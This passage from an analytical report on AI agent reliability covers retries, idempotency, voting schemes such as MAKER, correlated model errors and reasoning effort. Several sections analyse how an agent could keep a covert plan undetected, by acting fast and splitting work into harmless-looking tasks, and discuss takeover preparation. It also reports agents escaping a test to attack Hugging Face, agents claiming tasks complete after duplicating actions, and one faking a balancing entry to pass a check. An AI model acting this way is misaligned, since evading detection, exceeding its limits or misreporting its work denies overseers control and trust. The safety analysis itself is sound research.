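Checking before retrying does not help if the original request is still in transit. The agent correctly finds no charge and sends a second request, and then both arrive. The leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs in this situation. They did so in 74% of runs when the network delivered a single request twice, because without an error they had no reason to check.

More careful reasoning cannot fully solve this problem. Li proves that an agent which can only check and resend cannot guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once unless it knows how long the request might stay in transit. Waiting two minutes before checking succeeded in 99% of runs when every delay was 90 seconds, but even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% when delays ranged up to two hours.

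A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the request arrives several times. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, the models used them in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Adding a key takes almost no thought, but developers have to build the service to accept it.

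An unreliable check can also be worse than none. When a service offered no way to look up an action that had fully or partly gone through, or was still in transit, the leading models asked a human in 87% of runs and duplicated 13% of the actions. When they could look up such actions, they duplicated about 30%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

### Restoring an agent's saved state

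Some agent systems save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after an error. This restores the agent's memory and perhaps its files, but it doesn't undo changes outside the checkpoint. Suppose the company saves the migration agent's state at step 400, the agent tells the sales department at step 410 that its data has moved, and the company restores the saved state at step 420. The department still has the message, but the agent has no record of sending it and will probably send it again.

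Wang and colleagues, citing *ACRFence* (2026), warn that restored agents can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Idempotency keys may not prevent this, because a language model writes each request afresh, and if the wording changes, a key calculated from it changes too. Li's agents caused no duplicates when they resent a delayed request with its original key, but in the two cases where an agent invented a new key, the action happened twice.

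Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 35, restoring the agent's state to just before the original error would have been enough. In 56, the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule was at fault, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. None of the runs changed an outside system, so restoring might succeed less often in work that involves payments or messages.

### The value of a retry

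Suppose an agent completes a task in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in $m$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^m,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt. With ten attempts, that is 97%. An unreliable agent can therefore become a reliable one if its failures cost nothing.

Now suppose that each failure ends the whole enterprise with probability $d$, for example by exposing it. The agent either succeeds at the first attempt, or fails without ending the enterprise and is back where it started. Its chance of eventual success $P$ therefore satisfies

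$$P = p + (1-p)(1-d)P,$$

which gives

$$P = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 30% and $d$ at 50%, $P$ is only 46%, even with unlimited attempts. The second attempt adds about 10 percentage points to $P$, and the third adds less than 4.

| Success per attempt | 1% of failures fatal | 10% fatal | 50% fatal | All fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
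| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by $d$, the probability that a failure is fatal. Halving $d$ therefore improves the odds of eventual success as much as doubling the odds of success on each attempt.

The formula also applies to individual steps. If an agent fails 0.1% of its routine steps and can retry after any failure that isn't fatal, it completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time when a tenth of its failures are fatal, and 61% of the time when half are. When all are fatal, the figure is 37%, as before. A plan of many easy steps can therefore succeed despite frequent slips if very few are fatal.

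Real attempts may not be independent. If an agent always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is still 30%, but retrying doesn't help. The value of $d$ can also rise after the first failure, because people who have caught one attempt will watch for the next. But an agent may also learn from a harmless failure and do better the second time.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

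In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated cyberattack in which an agent had to take over a corporate network in 32 steps. These steps are far larger than single actions, as AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10.

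In both results, the network had no active defenders and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so $d$ was zero in the formula. If half of all failed attempts had led to permanent discovery, the April model's chance of eventual success would have been 46% and the newer version's 75%. These figures are only illustrations, because the test did not measure $d$. Defenders might also have stopped some of the attempts that AISI counted as successes, which would lower $p$.

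AISI has since tested models on a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not expected any public model to complete the test in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

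Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Even so, slips were evidently not much of an obstacle. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and about 73 million tokens per run. An agent that works for that long must either make few serious errors or recover from most of them.

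The network again had no security team, human or AI, but this time it had automated protection software. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

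Skill at attacking and skill at staying hidden do not necessarily improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on tests by the security company Irregular, found that the average success rate in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evading detection. This compares only two models, but it suggests that $p$ can rise quickly without a matching fall in $d$.

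### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Outside the laboratory, attackers face real defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

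The division of work resembled a plan of many low-effort actions and a few hard decisions. Anthropic, which makes Claude and had direct access to the records of its use, estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, at times making several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about how independent Claude was.

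Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the errors Anthropic describes could be caught by a check as simple as trying the login. But a failed login can alert a defender, so checking a false result may be riskier for an attacker than comparing two invoice totals is for the migration agent.

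The attackers had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the volume of routine work helped expose the operation.

### Whether many agents can replace a reliable one

Attacking 30 organisations at once can make up for a low success rate, because a failure against one target need not prevent success against another. But all the attacks ran through Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could detect them and close the accounts behind them, even if the attempts looked independent to the attacker.

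In July 2026, many more agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

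The attack involved 700 agents, but it may not have needed that many. Large numbers help most when only one agent has to succeed and the others can use what it found, for instance when it posts a working method on a board. They help much less when every agent has to get something right, and they also increase the risk of discovery.

Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 0.1% chance of exposing the whole group, and otherwise achieves nothing. If $m$ agents act at the same time and independently, the chance that at least one succeeds and none exposes the group is

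$$0.999^m - 0.989^m.$$

The chance that at least one agent succeeds and none gives the group away is 57% for 100 agents. It peaks at about 72% for 240, then falls to 50% for 700 and 30% for 1,200. With 1,200 agents, a success is almost certain, but one of them will probably give the group away. If the agents acted one after another and stopped at the first success, they would take longer, but their chance would be 91%, because most would never need to act.

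Communication can shift this balance in either direction. Agents that share what they learn are more likely to succeed because they can avoid repeating each other's failures. But a wrong belief can spread through the same messages, so the agents' errors are no longer independent. The messages are also evidence, and METR used the records of the Hugging Face attack to work out who took part.

### How soon discovery has to come

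Slips that cannot be undone are a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on secrecy. An agent can repeat a failed upload without much harm, but it cannot try again after a slip has led somebody to shut it down. Each routine step adds to the risk because it is another chance to leave a trace. If this reading is right, the AISI results overstate what the same models could do against defenders who respond, and the fabricated results in the espionage campaign are the kind of error that would ruin a covert plan.

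The incidents of 2025 and 2026 can also be read less reassuringly, because they were often discovered late. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the espionage campaign, the attackers had already entered several organisations and apparently handed their access to other teams. Anthropic then needed ten days to determine the full extent of the operation.

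AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case in AISI's own tests. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents under test had already taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

A slip therefore counts towards $d$ only if somebody notices it and stops the plan before it succeeds. Diario TI reports that Haigh made a similar point about the newest models. He expects their attacks to be detectable, but this helps only if defenders react in time. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an attack in each hour. If they can stop it at once, a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, has a 45% chance of finishing. If they need ten hours to respond, they must notice the attack in the first 5.4 hours to stop it, and its chance of finishing rises to 76%.

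Speed has a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and a run that long would finish only 11% of the time with the same hourly risk and an immediate response. Quick, low-effort actions could therefore make a covert plan safer for the agent by leaving less time for somebody to notice it, even if they cause a few more slips. This advantage disappears if defenders react to suspicious actions rather than to time spent in the network, because doing the same actions faster does not make them less suspicious.

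The known incidents cannot show how often slips go unnoticed, because they exclude attacks that nobody has discovered. They also involved goals that an agent could reach within hours or days. Data thieves have to stay hidden only until they have copied the data out. An AI system gathering money and computers for a later takeover would have to stay hidden, or at least avoid any effective response, for as long as the preparations lasted. Discovery a week after a slip could still come soon enough to stop such a plan.

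## Can repetition and checking make cheap steps reliable?

An agent can guard against a careless step by repeating it several times and comparing the results, or by having something else check it. Both remedies are older than AI agents. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that it could, because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with unreliable components. His design runs three copies of a calculation and feeds the results into a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of them share.

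If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3.$$

A majority vote among three independent copies cuts an error rate of 1% to 0.03%. A single vote at the end of a long calculation would come too late, because by then most copies would contain an error. Von Neumann therefore placed majority gates throughout the machine to remove errors before they build up. The gates can also fail, and with three-input gates the scheme works only if each gate errs less than one time in six. Agents have an advantage because ordinary software can count their votes and almost never miscounts.

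### How MAKER votes on every step

MAKER, the system that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, applies von Neumann's idea to language models (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). It splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to a new agent, meaning a separate call to the model. For the puzzle, each agent receives the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position. The agent doesn't see the history of earlier answers, so it has no earlier mistakes to imitate.

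MAKER then samples the same step repeatedly and counts identical answers as votes. It stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position to the next agent. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format before counting, and samples a new one instead of trying to repair it. When an agent writes pages about a simple move, its reasoning has usually gone wrong.

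Suppose that each vote is correct with probability $p$, independently, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If $p$ is above 50%, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

The formula follows from pairing each possible sequence of votes with its opposite. With $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins if the votes are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. If every vote is swapped, the sequence becomes right, wrong, right, right, right, and the correct answer wins. The first sequence has three more wrong votes than right ones, so it is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3$ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the wrong answer's total probability of winning to the correct answer's.

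With $p$ at 99% and $k$ at 3, voting reduces the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million, using about three votes per step on average. The Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so MAKER would still make about one error on average and finish without any only 34% of the time. With $p$ at 99.9% and the same $k$, the error rate after voting is about one in a billion and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%.

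Longer plans need surprisingly few extra votes. Over $n$ steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is about $n\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$. Keeping it below a small number $\delta$ requires

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}.$$

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, each additional vote in the lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a plan 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The table shows the lead required for a 95% chance of no error in the whole plan.

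| Accuracy of one vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 |

The average number of votes per step is about $k/(2p-1)$. A million-step task would need about three votes per step at 99.9% accuracy, but about 210 at 60%. If the migration agent made an error on 1% of its steps, it would almost never complete 1,000 steps without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes would raise its success rate to 99.9% and use about three times as many tokens, if the formula's assumptions held.

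Voting on longer answers costs much more because two long answers rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each answer. By their formula, an agent with 99% accuracy would cost more than 10,000 times as much if it had to produce 1,000 steps at a time instead of one.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got a single move wrong. The rate hardly changed as they added disks, and small models without a reasoning mode did about as well as more advanced ones. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but OpenAI's much cheaper gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. Its error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for short answers and about 1 in 10 for answers longer than about 700 tokens. For a 95% chance of success, the formula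 gave $k = 3$.

With that setting and a limit of 750 tokens per answer, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. *Ingest*, an online summary of the paper, puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. Most of that paid for the first three votes on each step, since few steps needed more.

One perfect run of this length is good evidence that voting worked. With 95% confidence, the error rate after voting is below about three in a million for this kind of step. But the steps took more effort than the choice of model suggests. The shortest answer that Meyerson and colleagues print from the first round of voting is 256 tokens long, because the model wrote out its working before giving each move. In the running-sum test, models had to answer without writing out any working.

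The errors were also not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the software discarded them. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Both answers contained the same wrong move but described different resulting positions, so they counted as votes for different candidates.

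### When more votes do not help

Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is correct. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved Gemma3-12B only marginally on the running-sum test. Step-by-step reasoning did much better, even though they drew enough answers in each turn for voting to use as many tokens.

The test's design probably explains much of the difference from MAKER. When each turn contained two words instead of one, models without reasoning nearly always failed, so the majority answer was seldom correct. The votes also came from the same conversation, and self-conditioning would bias all of them towards the errors already in it. MAKER's agents saw no earlier errors and could reason about each move. If so, repetition complements a small amount of reasoning and a clean context but does not replace them.

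Even with a clean context, voting can fail on a few steps. *LEAD* tested MAKER-style voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The models received the solution strategy, and GPT-5.2 and o4-mini used low reasoning effort. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 completed the puzzle.

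| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |

Voting fixed the failures on puzzles with 14 and 16 pieces a side but made no difference with 15, where the model consistently got some moves wrong. A larger $k$ would only have made the wrong answer more certain to win. A puzzle with 15 pieces doesn't look harder to a person than one with 16, so it would be difficult to predict which steps the model will consistently get wrong. If only one step in 100,000 is of this kind, a plan of 1,000 steps will avoid them 99% of the time, but a plan of a million steps will almost certainly include one.

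LEAD treats disagreement between answers as a warning. If several answers to a step agree, the system accepts them. If they differ, it has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then votes on what those longer answers contain. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. But the method would miss an error that every answer shared, because the answers would agree.

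Voting also takes more votes when the majority is narrow. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of votes per step can grow with the logarithm of the plan's length, even when there are many possible wrong answers. But the number in its theorem also grows with the inverse square of the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, so halving that lead requires about four times as many votes.

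Votes also have to be comparable. Agents that choose the same disk write the same move, but agents telling the sales department that its data has moved will word their messages differently. Another model could judge whether the messages mean the same thing, though it would sometimes be wrong. For the 300 uploads, the agents could vote on the command and its date format. They should vote before anyone runs the command, because a vote can then prevent mistakes that cannot be undone, such as sending a wrong email. Comparing invoice totals can reveal a bad upload only afterwards.

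### How often models share errors

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, the moves that were hard for one model were mostly not the ones that were hard for another. But results from tests of knowledge and judgment are much less encouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on several sets of questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A company that replaces its models with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors but also less benefit from a vote among them.

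*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can fail even with many models if they make the same mistakes. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which model that was.

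A panel can be worse than its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose one agent errs 1% of the time and two weaker ones each err 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 1.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best agent. If the two weaker agents always fail together, that figure rises to at least 10%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reaches a similar result for three agents under a conservative approximation, and attributes most of the voting system's failures to the two weaker agents outvoting the strongest.

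Agreement among copies of one model is even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to give it with high confidence, so repeated sampling would not have exposed these errors. The comparison closest to statistical significance had only 12 shared wrong answers, too few to show that the overlap was more than chance.

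These tests mostly measure false beliefs, whereas MAKER's errors were slips in following a known rule, and that difference matters more than the number of models. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both trials. Each trial would have had only about ten errors, at about one per 1,000 moves, so the result rules out a large overlap but not a small one. The full run is stronger evidence that most of the slips were random. In the migration, voting should catch an agent that swaps the day and month in one batch. It would probably not catch an agent that believes "closed" means "paid", because another copy with the same information is likely to believe it too.

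Disagreement among agents can still show which answers to check. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three Gemini 3 Pro agents researched the answers to 1,499 questions about events and disagreed on 131 (8.7%). Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a tiebreaker, overruled the majority in 26% of those cases. A person could review the 131 disputed questions much more easily than all 1,499. But the agents shared weaknesses, such as difficulty with search forms and long PDFs, and if they all missed the same evidence and agreed on an answer, it would not have reached the tiebreaker.

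### Attempts to go beyond puzzles

MAKER needs someone to divide the task into steps beforehand. This is easy in the Towers of Hanoi, where every step is one move and a short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. The uploads in the migration have the same properties, but the agent may not discover until step 400 that it has to plan again.

Meyerson and colleagues tried to automate the splitting of a task into steps in a small experiment on multiplication. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, another voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. The system chose its own steps, but multiplication problems have known answers and split neatly into smaller ones. Cognizant's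 *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the developers' own account of MAKER, lists planning and idea generation as the next things to attempt.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes decomposition and voting for business systems. It applies a rule from distributed computing, that $2f+1$ machines can tolerate $f$ failures, to agents that give wrong answers. In a group of five, three correct agents can outvote two wrong ones. The rule is sound, but it does not give the probability that three of the five will be wrong together, which shared errors increase.

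Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that the boundaries between steps are rarely known in real work and that MAKER achieves reliability by brute force. In their alternative, a small model handles routine decisions and a larger one handles uncertain ones. They also tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, so their results do not show that the approach works when the steps are unknown. No published result seems to match MAKER's reliability on open-ended work of comparable length.

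### Code and tests

Many low-effort steps do not need a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the migration agent could upload every batch with one script. If the script swapped dates, it would do so in every batch, so checking a few dates from a trial batch would reveal the mistake. The check also has to cover unusual records, because a script that handles ordinary invoices correctly can still mishandle one with no date.

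Taking a majority vote among several independently written programs improves reliability less than independent failures would allow, because the programs often fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people wrote programs to the same specification, and these shared failures were far more common than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure this loss for programs written by AI, by dividing the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have given. For example, if three programs each pass 90% of tests and their failures are independent, a majority vote should pass 97.2%. If the vote passes only 92%, the improvement is 2 percentage points instead of 7.2, or 28% of what independence would have given.

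Automatic tests avoid some of this problem because they compare the result with something other than the model's opinion. The value of any check depends on how much more readily it passes correct work than incorrect work, a ratio that *Odds Law* (2026) uses to measure checkers. If a check passes correct steps with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$\text{odds of being correct after passing} = \frac{a}{b} \times \text{odds before}.$$

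Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right and a check passes 98% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. Among the steps that pass, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But in 1,000 steps, the check will reject about 20 correct steps and 9 wrong ones. The agent then has to investigate all 29 and may damage a correct step while trying to repair it. An exact test, such as comparing record counts, can avoid nearly all false alarms, though comparing counts will miss any error that leaves the count unchanged.

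Repeated checks help only if they can catch different errors. Comparing the record counts a second time adds almost nothing, but also comparing the invoice totals would catch a wrong amount. An agent can also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work. For example, if told to make the totals match, it could add a false balancing entry. A passed check is therefore weaker evidence of correct work when the agent is better at passing tests.

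### A second model as checker

Some steps have no exact test, so developers use another model to judge them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these judgments from fixed tests of format or consistency, because a model in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Fan and colleagues found that AI judges can also miss errors even when given the complete record.

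A checker may do better if it examines the evidence at the point where answers diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) groups the agents' reasoning into branches and gives an auditing model the steps that led to each. The auditor can then choose a minority's answer with good evidence over a majority's repeated mistake. But the auditor has nothing to compare when all the agents make the same assumption.

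For such errors, the checker needs information that the agents did not use. Wang and colleagues concluded from failed runs that the most useful safeguards would be settling the requirements before work starts, reading evidence the agent ignored, and checking its beliefs against the outside system. In the migration, a second model should therefore look up the payments itself rather than reread the agent's explanation of what "closed" means.

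These safeguards would help a dangerous plan less evenly than they help the migration. Voting happens before an action, so it need not leave extra traces on a victim's network, although the company running the model could still see the additional requests. Testing a stolen password does leave a trace on that network. MAKER's developers argue that giving each agent a tiny task makes AI systems easier to control, because no agent sees or influences much. But the attackers who used Claude for espionage also divided their work into small tasks so that each would look harmless. Small steps are easier to inspect individually, but someone still has to examine them together to recognize a harmful plan.

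### How people compare

People make mistakes in routine work too, and safety engineers have published estimates of how often. THERP, a method described in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes estimates of the chance that a worker skips an item in a written procedure. For procedures with more than ten items, that chance is about 0.3% if the worker ticks off each item and 1% if there is nothing to tick. HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, assigns basic error rates to broad types of task.

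| Type of task in HEART | Basic error rate |
|---|---|
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with scant attention | 9% |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 2% |
| Completely familiar, done by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.04% |

These estimates suggest that perfect execution is an unreasonable standard for people or agents, though they rely partly on expert judgment, and one human task may contain several of an agent's steps. A person with an error rate of 0.04% would complete 1,000 tasks without a mistake 67% of the time, and a person with an error rate of 2% would almost never do so. The rate of about 0.1% for gpt-4.1-mini falls within the human range, although moving one disk by a written rule is simpler than most jobs. Organisations complete long projects because people notice and repair many of their mistakes, and because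 most mistakes do not ruin the project.

A second person helps less than simple multiplication suggests. THERP estimates that someone checking routine work against written material will miss about 10% of errors. Two independent checkers would miss 1%. But colleagues may trust each other or make the same assumption, so THERP raises the second person's chance of failure when the first has already failed. If $N$ is the second checker's ordinary chance of missing an error, its formula for high dependence is

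$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = \frac{1+N}{2}.$$

With $N$ at 10%, the second checker misses 55% of the errors the first one missed, so together they miss 5.5% of all errors. Adding the second checker nearly halves the number of missed errors, while adding an independent one would cut it tenfold. A second copy of the same AI model, reading the same history, may well be closer to the dependent checker than to the independent one.

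People also notice slips more easily than wrong decisions. In 1984 David Woods studied experienced nuclear power plant crews in simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their wrong diagnoses, which only outsiders noticed. The same pattern probably holds in work as different as a data migration, because a slip produces a result the person did not intend, while a wrong decision can produce exactly the result they expected.

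## Does more reasoning on every step make an agent more reliable?

Voting and checking add work around each step. A company could instead raise the agent's reasoning effort for all 1,000 steps. This might work, because reasoning before each answer stopped models from imitating their own mistakes in the running-sum test. But the agent would also reason at length about steps it already gets right, and the extra reasoning might change which actions it takes as well as how carefully it carries them out.

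A higher average score is only part of being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also covers whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. An agent could solve more tasks at higher effort and still fail on some that it used to solve, which matters to a company with only one migration to run.

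### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave eight models the same tasks, instructions and tools, and changed only the effort setting. Two of their four benchmarks consist of single questions, with 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The other two need an agent. In Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the agent works by typing commands into a computer, and in the 44 tasks they took from SWE-Bench Pro, it must fix problems in existing software.

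On the mathematics problems, seven of the eight models did better at their highest effort level than at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, went from 76% to 97%. The results for agents are less consistent. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench, where "highest" means the top level tested for each model.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
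| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 65% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 49% | 63% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 57% | 71% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | – | 72% | 72% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 36% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 78% | 81% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65% | 56% | 64% | 70% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Six models did better at their highest level than at their lowest level that used reasoning, but Kimi K3 did worse. Three models did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Developers produce the levels in different ways, often by penalising long answers during training, which does not guarantee that a higher level is better on every task.

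Even a clear gain on each task can leave a long plan unreliable. If a plan had ten such tasks in a row, failures were independent, and no task could be retried, Sol would complete the plan 7% of the time at low effort and 21% at high effort.

### Tasks that higher effort loses

When Sun and colleagues raised Sol from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

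These reversals don't prove that extra reasoning did harm, because each agent attempted each task only once at each effort level. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks at either level. On average, it will solve five only at the lower level and five only at the higher one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Sol's eight and five would occur 58% of the time.

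Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort rose from high to extra-high. But an agent with an even chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row about 6% of the time, and they acknowledge that the losses were about as frequent as chance would produce.

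Some losses may also come from time and cost limits on each run. Terminal-Bench stops an agent that takes too long, and SWE-Bench Pro counts a run that costs more than $5 as a failure even if the repair works. An agent that reasons more is more likely to reach either limit.

### What the extra effort costs

The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more effort could not have improved the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were much smaller. Sol's average cost rose 2.5-fold between low and extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, and from $0.27 to $1.24 on SWE-Bench Pro.

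Reasoning accounts for only part of the increase. An agent at higher effort also tends to take more steps, and the model has to process the growing history again each time it is called. If each call adds $h$ tokens to the history, the total that the model reads over $T$ calls is about

$$h + 2h + \dots + Th = \frac{hT(T+1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the number of calls therefore nearly quadruples the amount of text read. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol went from 14.7 calls to 28.4. The formula predicts a 3.6-fold rise in reading, and Sol's reading charges rose about 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60. On DeepSWE, reading made up 69 to 91% of the bill, so counting only generated tokens would miss most of the cost of a long run.

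Turning reasoning off can cost more for the same reason, if the agent then needs enough extra steps. On tasks that it solved at every effort level, Luna made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each task cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning because Luna read so much more, even though it generated no reasoning tokens.

### What agents do with the extra effort

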